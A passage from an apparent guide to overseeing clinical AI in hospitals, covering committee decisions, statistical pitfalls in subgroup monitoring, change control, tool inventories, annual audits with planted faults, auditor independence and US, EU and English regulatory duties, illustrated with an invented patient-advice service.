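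| Restrict | The problem affects a use or group that staff can identify | Nurses approve every reply about blood thinners |
| Change | Staff know the cause and have tested a fix | The technical owner installs new instructions on painkillers |
| Pause | The risk is serious and nobody knows its cause or extent | Unsafe drug advice appears in several patient groups |
| Retire | The benefit no longer justifies the risk or the work | Clinicians override most recommendations |

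The provider's board has to confirm a decision to retire the service, since it gave the original approval. For the other decisions, the minutes should name an owner, a deadline and the evidence that would change the committee's mind. A decision to continue also needs a reason, or the committee will choose it by default when a meeting runs out of time.

### When a difference between groups is noise

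*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. Joyce and colleagues consider such differences a patient-safety risk, and mention rural patients and types of insurance as well as the usual demographic groups. The committee has good reason to ask for results by group, but a month of data on a small group can easily be misleading.

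Suppose patients with kidney disease receive 4% of the invented service's recommendations, or 480 a month, and clinicians override 8% of recommendations for every group. The standard deviation of the monthly rate for kidney patients is:

*√(0.08 × 0.92 / 480) = 1.24 percentage points*

In 19 months out of 20, the rate will fall between about 5.6% and 10.4%. A rate of 10% in March is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong. If the committee looks at ten separate groups of this size, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside those limits in a given month, even if all ten have the same underlying rate.

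The gap between the highest and lowest group is even more misleading, because chance alone creates one:

| Data pooled | Margin of error for one group | Average gap between the highest and lowest of ten identical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | ±2.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 6 months | ±1.0 point | 1.6 points |
| 12 months | ±0.7 points | 1.1 points |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows mathematically that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average for this reason. It warns that developers who trust them may sacrifice more accuracy than necessary to close a gap that is partly noise. A statistician can subtract the part due to chance. If the ten monthly rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their variance is 2.25. Sampling accounts for about 1.53 of that, leaving 0.72, which corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.85 points.

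The problem is worse for serious faults because they are rarer than overrides. Suppose readers find faults in 12 of the 1,500 messages they read in a month, and two of those 12 are among the 60 messages from patients with kidney disease. The group's fault rate is 3.3%, about four times the overall rate of 0.8%. If the true rates were equal, two or more faults would appear among those 60 messages in about 8% of months. With ten such groups, at least one would show this pattern in 58% of months.

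The committee should still pay attention to monthly differences. If the true override rate for kidney patients rose to 10%, one month's figure would exceed the upper limit only 38% of the time. Pooling six months of data would detect the rise about 96% of the time, but six months is a long time to wait if the overrides reflect dangerous advice.

The better response is usually to collect more evidence immediately. Readers could check another 300 messages from patients with kidney disease, which takes 15 hours and uses about four days of those patients' messages. If the fault rate is 3.3%, they should find about ten faults, compared with two or three if it is 0.8%. The sample has to be new, because the messages that raised the suspicion can't also be used to confirm it. A single fault that could have killed somebody needs an investigation regardless of the statistics.

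### How UCSF chose what to measure

A committee that tracks everything will get too many false alarms, so it has to select its measures. UCSF developed a method for this, using its AI scribes as the test case. Staff first listed measures from published studies and sorted them by topic. A panel of AI officers, informatics specialists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each one from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. According to *IMPACC Monitoring*, measures went forward if they scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups worked out which notes to sample, where the data would come from and how to analyze it, and the full panel met again to agree on the final set of measures.

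UCSF calls this a modified Delphi process. In a Delphi process, experts rate items separately, see the group's responses and then rate the items again, which makes it harder for one senior person to dominate. *Building Trust in AI Scribes* (Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel settled on 14 measure concepts covering fairness, robustness, effects on workflow, value and clinicians' experience.

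The two cut-offs are sensible for a first set, because the committee needs measures it can collect. But they also exclude important measures that are hard to collect. For example, "how often a wrong note changed a patient's treatment" would be dropped if panelists rated it 9 for importance and 3 for feasibility, although it may be what a safety committee most wants to know. The committee could list such measures and pass them to the annual auditors, who have more time. UCSF's description of the panel mentions no patients, who might have rated some measures differently. Expert agreement also doesn't establish that a measure predicts harm.

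The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a coalition of health systems and technology companies, includes a target that clinicians in blinded comparisons should prefer the AI's summary to a clinician's more than half the time. Readers may well prefer a fluent summary that omits an allergy, and CHAI asks for correctness, completeness and safety to be reported separately.

In the longer term, UCSF aims to replace periodic manual checks with continuous automatic ones that have set criteria for calling in a person, according to its *IMPACC News*. That would shorten the committee's meeting papers, but members would still have to decide what to do about the results.

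### Change control

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that an oversight body approve the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on and the procedure for updates before launch. Later changes to the service or its patients should prompt a reassessment in proportion to the risk.

If every change had to wait for a monthly meeting, staff would either leave small faults in place or fix them without telling anyone. The committee can avoid this by approving some kinds of change in advance, with conditions:

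| Change | Who approves it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, use, site or patient group; new cut-off or threshold | Full committee | Tests on local cases, results by group, a tested rollback |
| New instructions or record template that could alter clinical advice | Chair, pharmacist and data scientist, between meetings | The 200 nightly questions, plus cases chosen for this change |
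| New laboratory code for an existing input; new screen layout | Clinical owner and technical owner | Nightly questions give their usual results; entry in the change log |
| Urgent repair of a dangerous fault or security hole | Technical owner and on-call clinician | A short test before release, extra reading after it, review at the next meeting |

Small updates can add up to a large change that the full committee never considers. If each of five delegated updates alters the answers to two of the 200 nightly questions, ten answers may have changed in total. Staff should therefore compare each new version with the last one the full committee approved, as well as with yesterday's.

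The FDA has a related arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, which *Organizational mechanisms in digital public health transformation* lists among the rules for updating models. A manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan. An update under the plan still needs a local check, because the manufacturer has not tested it with the hospital's record templates and staff.

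Vendor updates are easy to miss. In the survey that Censinet announced, 51% of organizations relied on release notes to learn about AI in vendors' products, and 51% relied on "informal ad hoc discovery". A hospital can detect updates more reliably by keeping its own record of the installed version, logging the version number with every output and running the nightly questions.

None of this helps with a product that the hospital doesn't know contains AI. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a discussion among about 50 health-system executives, faculty and sponsors. Speakers said AI features were appearing in finance and personnel software that hospitals already owned. Jennifer McCaney, UCLA Health's chief innovation officer, argued that no health system can monitor all of it and that hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by how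 well they monitor their own products. A hospital can at least require in its contracts that new AI features arrive switched off. Joyce and colleagues also advise hospitals to reassign responsibility for a tool when its owner changes jobs. The reassignment belongs in the change log for the same reason a new model does.

### One committee or many

Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warns that a single committee can become "a choke point". He told Becker's Hospital Review that Emory encourages its specialties and departments to govern their own AI because specialists know best what they need. These groups pass a decision upward when a tool deals with patients on its own or can act as an agent, or when there is a conflict of interest or unauthorized use.

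There is some evidence of a bottleneck. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders from more than 20 US health systems and on a survey. Most systems received four to six new proposals a month, and half of them decided fewer than three. A committee that receives five proposals a month and decides three will have 24 waiting after a year. Over 75% of the systems had two or fewer full-time staff to run the program. Elion sells help with vetting health technology, so it benefits if hospitals feel overwhelmed, but the numbers are plausible.

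The case for a central committee is that it is more independent and consistent. A cardiology department that wants a tool is poorly placed to judge it, and Emory's triggers depend on the department recognizing them. A central committee can also refuse a popular product. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, dropped its AI scribe vendor when the company could not meet the health system's patient data requirements, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance made the decision. A central committee is also more likely to notice when a language model makes the same mistake in several departments.

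Joyce and colleagues describe a compromise tried at Bryan Health in Nebraska. A central group first decides whether a proposal needs full review. If it does, five smaller groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each apply their own 12 questions, and the central group combines the findings. Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after launch.

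That gap is common, and neither structure closes it. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the most common duty of AI governance groups is setting data policy, and that organizations often use them to vet vendors. A committee that spends its whole meeting on new proposals has no time to review the tools already used in patient care. Committees can put existing tools first on the agenda or hold separate meetings for approval and monitoring.

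No study appears to have compared how central and distributed oversight affect patients. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* cautions that many recommended safeguards are theoretical or rest on expert opinion. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to let departments approve low-risk tools and run their own huddles, and to centralize high-risk approvals, minimum standards and the list of tools.

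### The problem of scale

Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. A committee that spent two hours a month reviewing 70 features would have an average of 1 minute 43 seconds for each. After a year of adding 12 a month, there would be 214 features and the average would fall to 34 seconds.

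Reviewing tools less often reduces the committee's workload only a little. *AI healthcare governance framework* suggests reviewing high-risk tools 3, 6 and 12 months after launch and then annually, moderate-risk tools at 6 and 12 months and then every two years, and low-risk tools once within the first year. These intervals would be too long for a service that answers 2,000 patients a day without a clinician's approval. Even at these intervals, if two of Inova's 12 monthly additions were high-risk, four moderate and six low, first-year reviews alone would soon reach 20 a month (2 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 1).

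Inova used to track its AI in spreadsheets and Word documents. It now uses a platform from Signal 1. Inova and Signal 1 developed standard sets of measures for different types of AI. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs, so staff add only the rest. Adding tools to the monitoring module took roughly six to eight weeks.

Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI, about a third of them built in-house. Its independent assurance lab tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, makes recommendations to the governance team and monitors the tools afterward. This arrangement is close to the separation Joyce and colleagues recommend, but the work takes many staff hours. Mount Sinai is testing whether Signal 1's platform can match the lab's existing process with less effort. It was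 about six weeks into the project when TechTarget interviewed its digital chief. Inova helped develop the platform, and neither hospital has reported whether the platform catches more faults.

### What the 84% and 10% figures mean

A committee can't oversee tools it doesn't know about. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and the person accountable for it. Many health systems' existing inventories also record the vendor, data inputs, version, approval status, known risks and monitoring.

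*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* (Davis, 2026), a guide drafted with the help of language models, states that 84% of US health systems have an AI steering committee but only 10% keep an automated inventory of the AI tools running in clinical settings. It cites a 2025 survey by Censinet and CHIME, an association of health-care information executives.

The original finding is weaker. Censinet, which sells risk-management software, announced the results in December 2025. The survey came from the CHIME Foundation, CHIME's affiliate for technology companies and professional services firms, and covered 51 healthcare organizations. The 10% is five organizations that used automated product monitoring to detect AI capabilities, but an organization without such monitoring may still keep a complete inventory by hand. Even if the 51 were a random sample, the true share using this monitoring could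 be anywhere from about 3% to 21%, and the true share with a committee from about 72% to 92%.

Other surveys suggest a smaller gap. In one reported by the Advisory Board (2025), 29% of respondents had put in place and enforced policies on model inventories, records of where models came from and sign-offs. Censinet elsewhere reports that 70% have governance committees and 30% have an inventory covering the whole organization. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems*, a larger survey of 233 health systems by the Healthcare Financial Management Association found that 70% had some kind of AI governance process, though only 18% had what the association considers a mature program. These figures suggest that most large US health systems have a committee and perhaps three in ten have a dependable list of what it should oversee.

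### What a small hospital can do

Small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large systems, according to the Advisory Board. HIT Consultant reports that only 15% of the smallest hospitals were highly confident that they could pass an AI audit.

*AI healthcare governance framework* recommends that organizations with limited digital capacity use existing bodies, such as clinical governance, risk and IT security, instead of setting up a new committee. One named person or team receives every proposal, sends each part to the right body, follows up the answers and keeps a register of approved tools. The framework also recommends that these organizations limit AI to lower-risk or operationally critical uses. *From principles to practice* explains that the framework's developers tested it in workshops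 and on example tools. Its advice is practical, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm.

The existing quality committee could give AI half an hour a month. One page could cover the register, any changes, safety events and a small sample of output. For AI scribes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write or dictate a brief note of their own for about one visit in 20 before they look at the AI's version, and then compare the two. A clinic with 40 visits a day would make two comparisons a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. If none of the 40 reveals a serious omission, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%, so the committee should combine results from multiple months before concluding that serious omissions are rare.

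Independence is the hardest requirement for a small hospital to meet, because the only doctor who understands the tool may also be the one who introduced it. She can present the results and leave the decision to others. The hospital could also exchange reviewers with a nearby hospital that uses the same product, which would give each an outsider's opinion and a second set of cases.

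## The annual audit

The committee judges the service every month, but it is poorly placed to judge its own work. If members stopped reading the papers in March, the minutes from April onward could look much the same as before. Once a year, people who do not run the service should therefore check whether it is still safe for its stated use, and whether continuous monitoring, the huddle and the committee did what the provider relied on them to do.

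An annual audit can reach different answers on whether a service was safe and whether its safety checks worked. A service may get through the year safely by luck while half its alarms are broken. It may also harm a small group of patients even though everyone did their job, because no single month had enough cases to reveal the harm. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that organizations regularly assess whether their existing metrics and controls are effective, but doesn't name an interval.

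### Internal, external and clinical audit

Hospitals use the word "audit" for several activities. In an *internal audit*, employees who don't run the service examine it and report to the board. They know the hospital and can get records quickly, but they may hesitate to criticize a project that their chief executive announced. In an *external audit*, an outside body examines the service. It has less to fear from the chief executive, but it knows less about local practice and usually sees only what the hospital shows it.

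A *clinical audit* compares care with a written standard, and either kind of auditor can carry it out. For the invented service, the standard might require a warning against ibuprofen in every reply to a patient on a blood thinner who asks about pain relief. Auditors take 100 such replies and find the warning in 93. The provider fixes the cause of the missing warnings, and the auditors check 100 new replies. A clinical audit produces direct evidence about care, but only on the points the standard covers.

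The annual audit needs a mix of internal, clinical and external review. Internal auditors can do most of the work, a clinical audit can cover the most dangerous kinds of advice, and an outsider can choose the cases or check the conclusions.

### Scope and version history

The auditors first write down the approved use, sites, patient groups and period that the audit covers. They then list every version of the model and of its instructions, record templates, cut-offs and filters, with the dates each was live. The change log should contain all of this, but the auditors should compare it with the version numbers saved with the outputs. A version that appears in the outputs but not in the log is a finding, because it means someone changed the service without approval.

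The auditors also check whether people use the service as approved. Suppose the provider approved it for adults' questions about their own health. The auditors read 300 random messages and find 12 from parents asking about a child. At that rate, the service answers about 80 such messages a day, though nobody has tested it on questions about children.

### Revalidation on fresh cases

The auditors check whether the current version is safe by testing it on recent local cases that were not used to train it, set its cut-offs or write its nightly questions. Clinicians decide the right answer for each case without seeing the AI's output.

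Suppose the auditors want to measure how well the service picks out messages that describe an emergency. They expect a sensitivity of about 90% and want to know it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of confirmed emergencies they need is:

*n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 138*

They would round this up to about 140. If the service caught 126 of the 140, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, and a more exact calculation puts the true value between about 84% and 94%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

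The 140 are confirmed positive cases, and finding them takes most of the work. If 1% of messages describe an emergency, the auditors have to read about 14,000 messages, which takes 700 hours at three minutes each. Other services have the same difficulty. At the cancer rate Kelly and colleagues found in London, a breast-screening site would need to screen almost 18,000 women to find 140 cancers.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely if auditors read all the messages that the service flagged as emergencies but only a small sample of the others. Suppose the service flagged 200 of the 14,000 messages, and 126 of those were real emergencies. The auditors read 1,500 of the remaining 13,800 and find two emergencies that the service missed. They would then estimate about 18 missed emergencies in total and a sensitivity of 87%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true sensitivity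 could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%.

It is better to search all 14,000 messages for a long list of worrying words, such as "chest", "faint" and "can't breathe". If the search picks out 1,400 messages that include 95% of the emergencies, the auditors can find about 133 emergencies in 70 hours. The search must be independent of the service's own method. It will still miss oddly worded messages, which the service is also likely to miss, so the audit will probably make the service look a little better than it is. The auditors can get some idea of how much by checking a random sample of the remaining messages.

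### Subgroups and comparisons with last year

The provider needs 140 emergency messages from each group of patients for which it wants the same precision. If patients with kidney disease send 4% of the emergency messages, a sample of 140 includes only five or six of theirs. Even if the service caught all six, its true sensitivity for these patients could be as low as 54%.

If the auditors chose emergencies at random, they would need about 3,500 to get 140 from kidney patients. They can use the records to identify kidney patients and read only those patients' messages. At 20 emergencies a day across the service, kidney patients send about 290 a year, so six months of messages would include about 140. A group that sends 1% of the emergencies sends only 73 a year, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For still smaller groups, the provider can pool cases with other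 hospitals that use the same version, or state in the safety case that it doesn't know how well the service works for those groups.

Detecting a change in sensitivity between years takes more cases than estimating it for one year. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, two yearly samples of 140 emergencies would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting the fall requires nearly 700 emergencies in each sample. Where the provider has kept the old version, the auditors should run both versions on the same cases, as Larsen and colleagues did with mammograms, so that differences between the two years' cases don't affect the comparison.

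Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask vendors, before buying a tool, whether they will validate it on a sample representative of the place where staff will use it. A vendor can also run the tool on a local sample for the yearly test, but the hospital should choose the cases and withhold the right answers until the vendor has returned the outputs.

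### The hazard log and the safety case

The evidence in a safety case goes out of date when the service changes, even if nobody edits the document. The auditors therefore take each claim and ask whether its evidence still applies to the version now in use. For the invented service, part of the result might be:

| Claim | Evidence at launch | What the auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| Replies take account of the patient's medicines | Tests with the old record template | The template has changed, so only tests since the repair count |
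| The service recognizes emergencies | A test of 140 emergencies | The vendor has since replaced the model, so the test must be repeated |
| Nurses can take over if the service stops | A drill on a weekday morning | Nobody has tried it at night, when fewer nurses are on duty |
| Only adults' questions reach the model | An age check when patients register | Parents use their own accounts to ask about children |

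The auditors also compare the hazard log with the year's complaints, near misses and published failures of similar products to find missing hazards and check the risk ratings. If wrong drug advice is still rated "unlikely" after three near misses, either the rating is wrong or the log should include the reason for keeping it.

People who write a safety case usually believe that the system is safe, and may collect only evidence that supports that belief. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An auditor can counter this bias by trying to write the opposite case, looking for the best evidence that the service is unsafe.

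### From report to closed action

The next step is to follow individual events through the whole system, as hospital inspectors already do. The Joint Commission's new AI certification, described below, uses "tracers", in which an assessor picks one tool from the hospital's inventory and asks for everything connected with it. In *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, says the assessor asked for the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate the tool, the process for introducing it and its risk assessment. The assessor then questioned people who use the tool.

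The annual audit can trace events in the same way. Suppose staff and patients reported 150 safety events and near misses during the year. The auditors trace every event that harmed a patient and a random 30 of the others. They should draw the 30 from original sources such as call logs and complaint letters, because the safety lead's list leaves out events she never heard about.

One of the 30 might be the call from the woman on warfarin. According to the record of that Wednesday's huddle, a clinician was to read about 70 replies by noon and phone anyone at risk. The auditors find notes for 66. The other four patients had moved to another clinic, and nobody called them. The log also lists as closed an action to make the record team warn the AI's owners about template changes. Somebody closed it after emailing the team, but the team changed another template in August without warning anyone.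 A check of the paperwork alone would have missed this, because the action had an owner, a deadline and a completion date.

The auditors also check whether staff took the promised action whenever a measure crossed its limit. They should use the raw data to recalculate when this happened, because the alarm log won't include alarms that failed to sound. They should also check the number of alarms. The invented service's 40 metrics should produce about 39 false alarms a year even if nothing goes wrong, so if the log contains only five, somebody has probably widened the limits or switched off an alarm.

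### Planting faults

Auditors can measure what share of faults the review layers catch by planting faults themselves. Real faults aren't enough for this, because nobody has a list of the ones the layers missed. Planted faults should never reach patients, so the auditors set up a test copy of the service with the same model, templates and monitoring rules. They feed it last month's messages with the patients' names removed, and then break it in known ways.

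The people who designed the monitoring shouldn't choose the faults, because they would tend to choose the ones they had designed it to catch, a weakness of the ClinGuard tests. Better sources are the hazard log, failures at other hospitals and an engineer with a talent for breaking things. Some invented results:

| Planted fault | Who or what should catch it | Promised within | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
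| The medication feed stops | Hourly check for missing lists | 1 hour | Caught in 40 minutes |
| Blood thinners vanish from otherwise complete lists | Nightly questions | The next morning | Caught the next morning |
| A different model version answers | Nightly questions | The next morning | Caught the next morning |
| A guardrail stops working | Hourly test message | 1 hour | Alarm sounded, but went to an engineer who had left |
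| One reply in 100 omits a drug warning | Daily readers | 5 days | Missed |

The auditors should time the staff's response as well as the alarm, because when the guardrail broke, software detected the fault but no person would have acted on it. To test the response properly, the auditors can send the test copy's alarms to the real on-call staff without warning them. A manager who knows about the test must be ready to step in before anyone pauses the real service.

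If the layers catch 24 of 30 planted faults, the measured rate is 80%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The provider can use this rate to estimate roughly how many real faults went unnoticed. If the layers also caught 24 real faults during the year, a rate of 80% would mean there were about 30, of which six were missed. With the true rate uncertain, the number missed could be between about three and 14. This assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is doubtful, because auditors can plant only the faults they can imagine. The results for each kind of fault are therefore more useful than the overall rate. In this example, the provider learns that its readers don't notice missing warnings.

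### Interviews and findings

Users know things about a tool that logs don't record. Klein says the certification's assessor wanted to know how staff really use the tool: "Do they follow it slavishly? Do they not even know it exists?" One of his emergency nurses replied that she treats its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

That answer is sensible, but a well-prepared member of staff would give it too. Auditors learn more by asking staff to demonstrate what they do. A clinician can bring up the last recommendation she overrode and explain why. A night nurse can show how he would switch the service off. Auditors should also talk to night and weekend staff, and to a few patients, without a manager in the room.

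Each finding needs evidence, an owner and a date. For the invented service, the report might include:

| Finding | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail alarms go to a former employee | Technical owner | Today |
| Nobody phoned four patients who may have had unsafe advice | Clinical owner | Today |
| Parents use the service for children | Committee chair | Restrict within a week; test or prohibit within 3 months |
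| Readers miss omitted warnings | Safety lead | New reading method within a month; planted faults again a month later |

If the auditors find a danger to patients, they raise it before the report is finished. Once it has the report, the board decides whether to renew, limit or withdraw its approval. In CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), an audit has much the same purpose, to inform the decision whether to "maintain, refine or sunset" the system.

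### What US hospitals have to do

No US rule appears to require hospitals to conduct the annual clinical AI audit described here. The closest thing to a national standard is the voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI issued in September 2025, which covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. They recommend that hospitals base monitoring on risk and check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative tools, but they set no interval for either. They also recommend that the hospital's board receive regular updates and that hospitals reserve the right to audit whether vendors comply with the data use agreement. A hospital that also wants to examine a vendor's tests and version history has to negotiate for that right.

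*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) observes that the guidance leaves many details to health care organizations, and that in the US it is unclear who is responsible for validating models. CHAI (2026) published eight playbooks in May 2026 to fill in some of these details. Its slides for community health centers recommend yearly reviews of AI policy and of vendors, but give no interval for retesting a model.

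The Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification in June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it covers five areas, including monitoring and reducing bias, and does not validate individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award in July. Ken Grubbs, who runs the Joint Commission's certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that the organization had tried not to be "too prescriptive", so that small hospitals could take part. This is reasonable, since at some clinics one person does several jobs. But two certified hospitals may monitor the same tool very differently as a result, and a certificate is weak evidence that any particular service is safe.

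NIST's AI framework is voluntary but may still matter in court. *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the US law firm Baker Donelson, reports that federal agencies and courts increasingly refer to the framework as evidence of responsible deployment.

CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals in one of its payment programs to assess themselves each year against all eight *SAFER Guides*, which are checklists of recommended safety practices for electronic health records. The CMS manual requires the 2025 edition from 2026, although the web page for the *SAFER Guides* still names the 2016 edition. The 2025 guide on organizational responsibilities has a new part on AI-enabled systems, and other guides cover decision support, test results and planning for outages. A hospital can reuse much of this assessment in its AI audit.

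CMS asks hospitals only whether they completed the assessment, yes or no. A hospital that answers "no" loses three-quarters of the yearly increase in its Medicare inpatient rates for one year. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) put the increase for fiscal 2027 at 2.3%, so the loss would be roughly 2% of the hospital's Medicare inpatient payments. A hospital that completed the assessment but followed few of the recommended practices could truthfully answer "yes" and avoid this loss.

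Even this attestation takes a lot of effort. CHIME told CMS that hospitals had spent millions of dollars and hours on it, and asked for at least two years without penalty before the new edition became mandatory. CMS did not grant the delay.

### Duties in Europe, and on manufacturers

Most of the binding rules on clinical AI apply to manufacturers. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers of devices in the higher-risk classes, IIb and III, must update a periodic safety report at least once a year. For class IIa, the interval is two years. The report summarizes what the manufacturer has learned from devices in use, including its conclusions about benefit and risk and an estimate of how many people use the device. A hospital should ask for a copy, but the figures combine data from many customers, so a failure at one site may not be visible.

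The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system, actively collecting and analyzing performance data for as long as the product is in use. Medical device manufacturers may build this into the monitoring they already do. Hospitals will have to monitor the high-risk systems they use according to the vendor's instructions. For medical devices, both duties start in August 2028.

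England requires hospitals to keep a safety case for the health software they deploy. Two matching standards are mandatory in the National Health Service, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organizations that deploy it. Each organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keep a hazard log and a safety case. It must review both documents when a change could affect safety, so the timing of reviews depends more on changes than on a fixed schedule. A hospital that follows DCB0160 properly already has most of the documents it needs for an annual audit.

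In the United States, the FDA's predetermined change control plans are optional, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it when making changes under the plan. The plan doesn't require the hospital to audit anything, but if the vendor shares it, the hospital's auditors can compare it with the version history.

International standards cover how an organization is managed, not how accurate a single model is. ISO 13485 covers quality management for medical devices and has been part of the FDA's binding rules for manufacturers since February 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI in any organization and is voluntary. Both require internal audits "at planned intervals" but let the organization choose the interval.

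| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | Force | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals and other providers | Voluntary | According to risk |
| SAFER Guides self-assessment | US hospitals in the Medicare program | Payment cut for a "no" | Yearly |
| DCB0160 | NHS organizations in England | Binding | Before use and after relevant changes |
| EU AI Act, monitoring in use | Hospitals that use high-risk systems | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Continuously |
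| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Vendors of high-risk systems | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Continuously |
| EU periodic safety reports | Device manufacturers | Binding | Every one or two years, by class |
| DCB0129 | Makers of health software used in the NHS | Binding | Before release and after relevant changes |
| FDA change control plan | Device manufacturers | Optional, then binding | At each planned update |
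| ISO 13485 | Device manufacturers | Binding in the US through FDA rules | Planned intervals |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organization that adopts it | Voluntary | Planned intervals |

### When the model has already gone

A yearly audit can easily examine a model that the vendor has already replaced. Suppose the current version of the invented service went live three weeks before the audit, and readers have checked 50 of its messages a day, or 1,050 in total. Even if they found no serious faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. Including results from older versions would make the current one look far better tested than it is.

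The objection is right about old performance data, which is why the audit revalidates the current version on fresh cases. It applies less to the rest of the audit, because the same people will answer the alarms and sit on the committee next year, whichever model they oversee. If they ignored a third of the thresholds under the old model, they will probably do so under the new one.

A vendor may also replace the model during the audit. Testing may take longer than a month, so the hospital can ask in its contract for the right to stay on one version until the test is over. If the vendor refuses, the auditors should save the test cases and the correct answers so that staff can run them again on the day of the update. A good set of confirmed cases may be the most useful result of the audit, but staff must replace some of them each year, or the vendor may start tuning its model to them.

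### Paperwork and care

Auditors can also spend all their time on documents, which are easy to request and compare, and which a hospital can prepare in advance. Klein's account of the certification mentions contracts, data, processes and interviews, but no review of patients' cases. Self-reports can't replace that review either, since staff may overestimate their progress, as staff on the HUSH wards did.

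The provider can guard against this by deciding in advance how the auditors will spend their time. At the invented service, they might spend at least half of it reading cases, planting faults and watching people work. They could attend two huddles without notice and phone the on-call number at 3 a.m. No one has tested whether such audits of clinical AI reduce harm to patients, but they can find problems that a review of documents would miss, such as the four patients nobody phoned.

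### Triggered audits

Some events should bring the audit forward. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendors and hospitals tell each other about updates that might need an unplanned performance check. The security analysis that CMS requires of hospitals is a useful precedent, because it is due at least once a year and whenever a hospital installs or upgrades a system.

Most events need only the triggered review that the huddle or the committee can organize. An independent audit is worth the extra effort when the layers themselves may have failed:

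- A patient, a journalist or another hospital discovers a serious fault that all three layers missed.
- The same fault returns after the committee has closed it.
- Someone alleges that staff hid events or altered thresholds.
- The committee goes two months without a quorum.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, and the provider wants to keep the old approval.

A triggered audit can be narrow. If a fault recurs after repair, the auditors might spend a week tracing that fault and ten other closed actions, and leave the revalidation for later.

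### Who can be an auditor

ISO 13485 forbids auditors from auditing their own work. In the invented service, this rules out the three role-holders, the committee's members and the daily readers. It should also rule out anyone who sold the service, built it or argued for buying it. The audit team still needs a clinician who understands the advice, someone who can read the logs and a statistician. They can come from other departments, a university or another hospital.

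Independence also depends on who receives the report. The auditors should send it straight to the board, because they have also audited the committee. The committee can correct factual errors in a draft and attach a reply, but it shouldn't be able to remove a finding.

An outside auditor has conflicts of interest too. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, so the board should choose and pay it, rather than the managers who run the service. A vendor's free audit of its own product is evidence, but it isn't an independent opinion. CHAI's members include technology companies, and its playbooks are a route to the Joint Commission's certification. A board shouldn't accept that certification in place of its own audit, though these ties don't make it biased.

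Changing the auditors every few years brings in people who haven't got used to the service's weaknesses. It also loses knowledge, since a new team may need weeks to understand the version history. Replacing one or two members at a time is a fair compromise, provided the newcomers choose some of the cases and planted faults.

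## How findings move between the layers, and what the whole costs

In the audit example, four patients who may have had unsafe advice never got a phone call. The huddle had recognized the fault and chosen the right action, but nobody made sure the last four names reached someone who would call those patients. Findings can get lost between layers even when each layer does its own job, so a provider needs rules for passing them on.

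### Rules for passing findings on

Every open item needs one owner, one record and one due date. The owner should be a named person, because if a department owns an item, each member can assume a colleague is dealing with it. The record has a number, which other meetings cite instead of starting their own notes. The huddle can extend the due date once. If the owner misses the second date, the software automatically sends the item to the next body up, so nobody has to decide to complain.

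For the invented service, the upward rules might be:

| Finding | Goes to | When |
|---|---|---|
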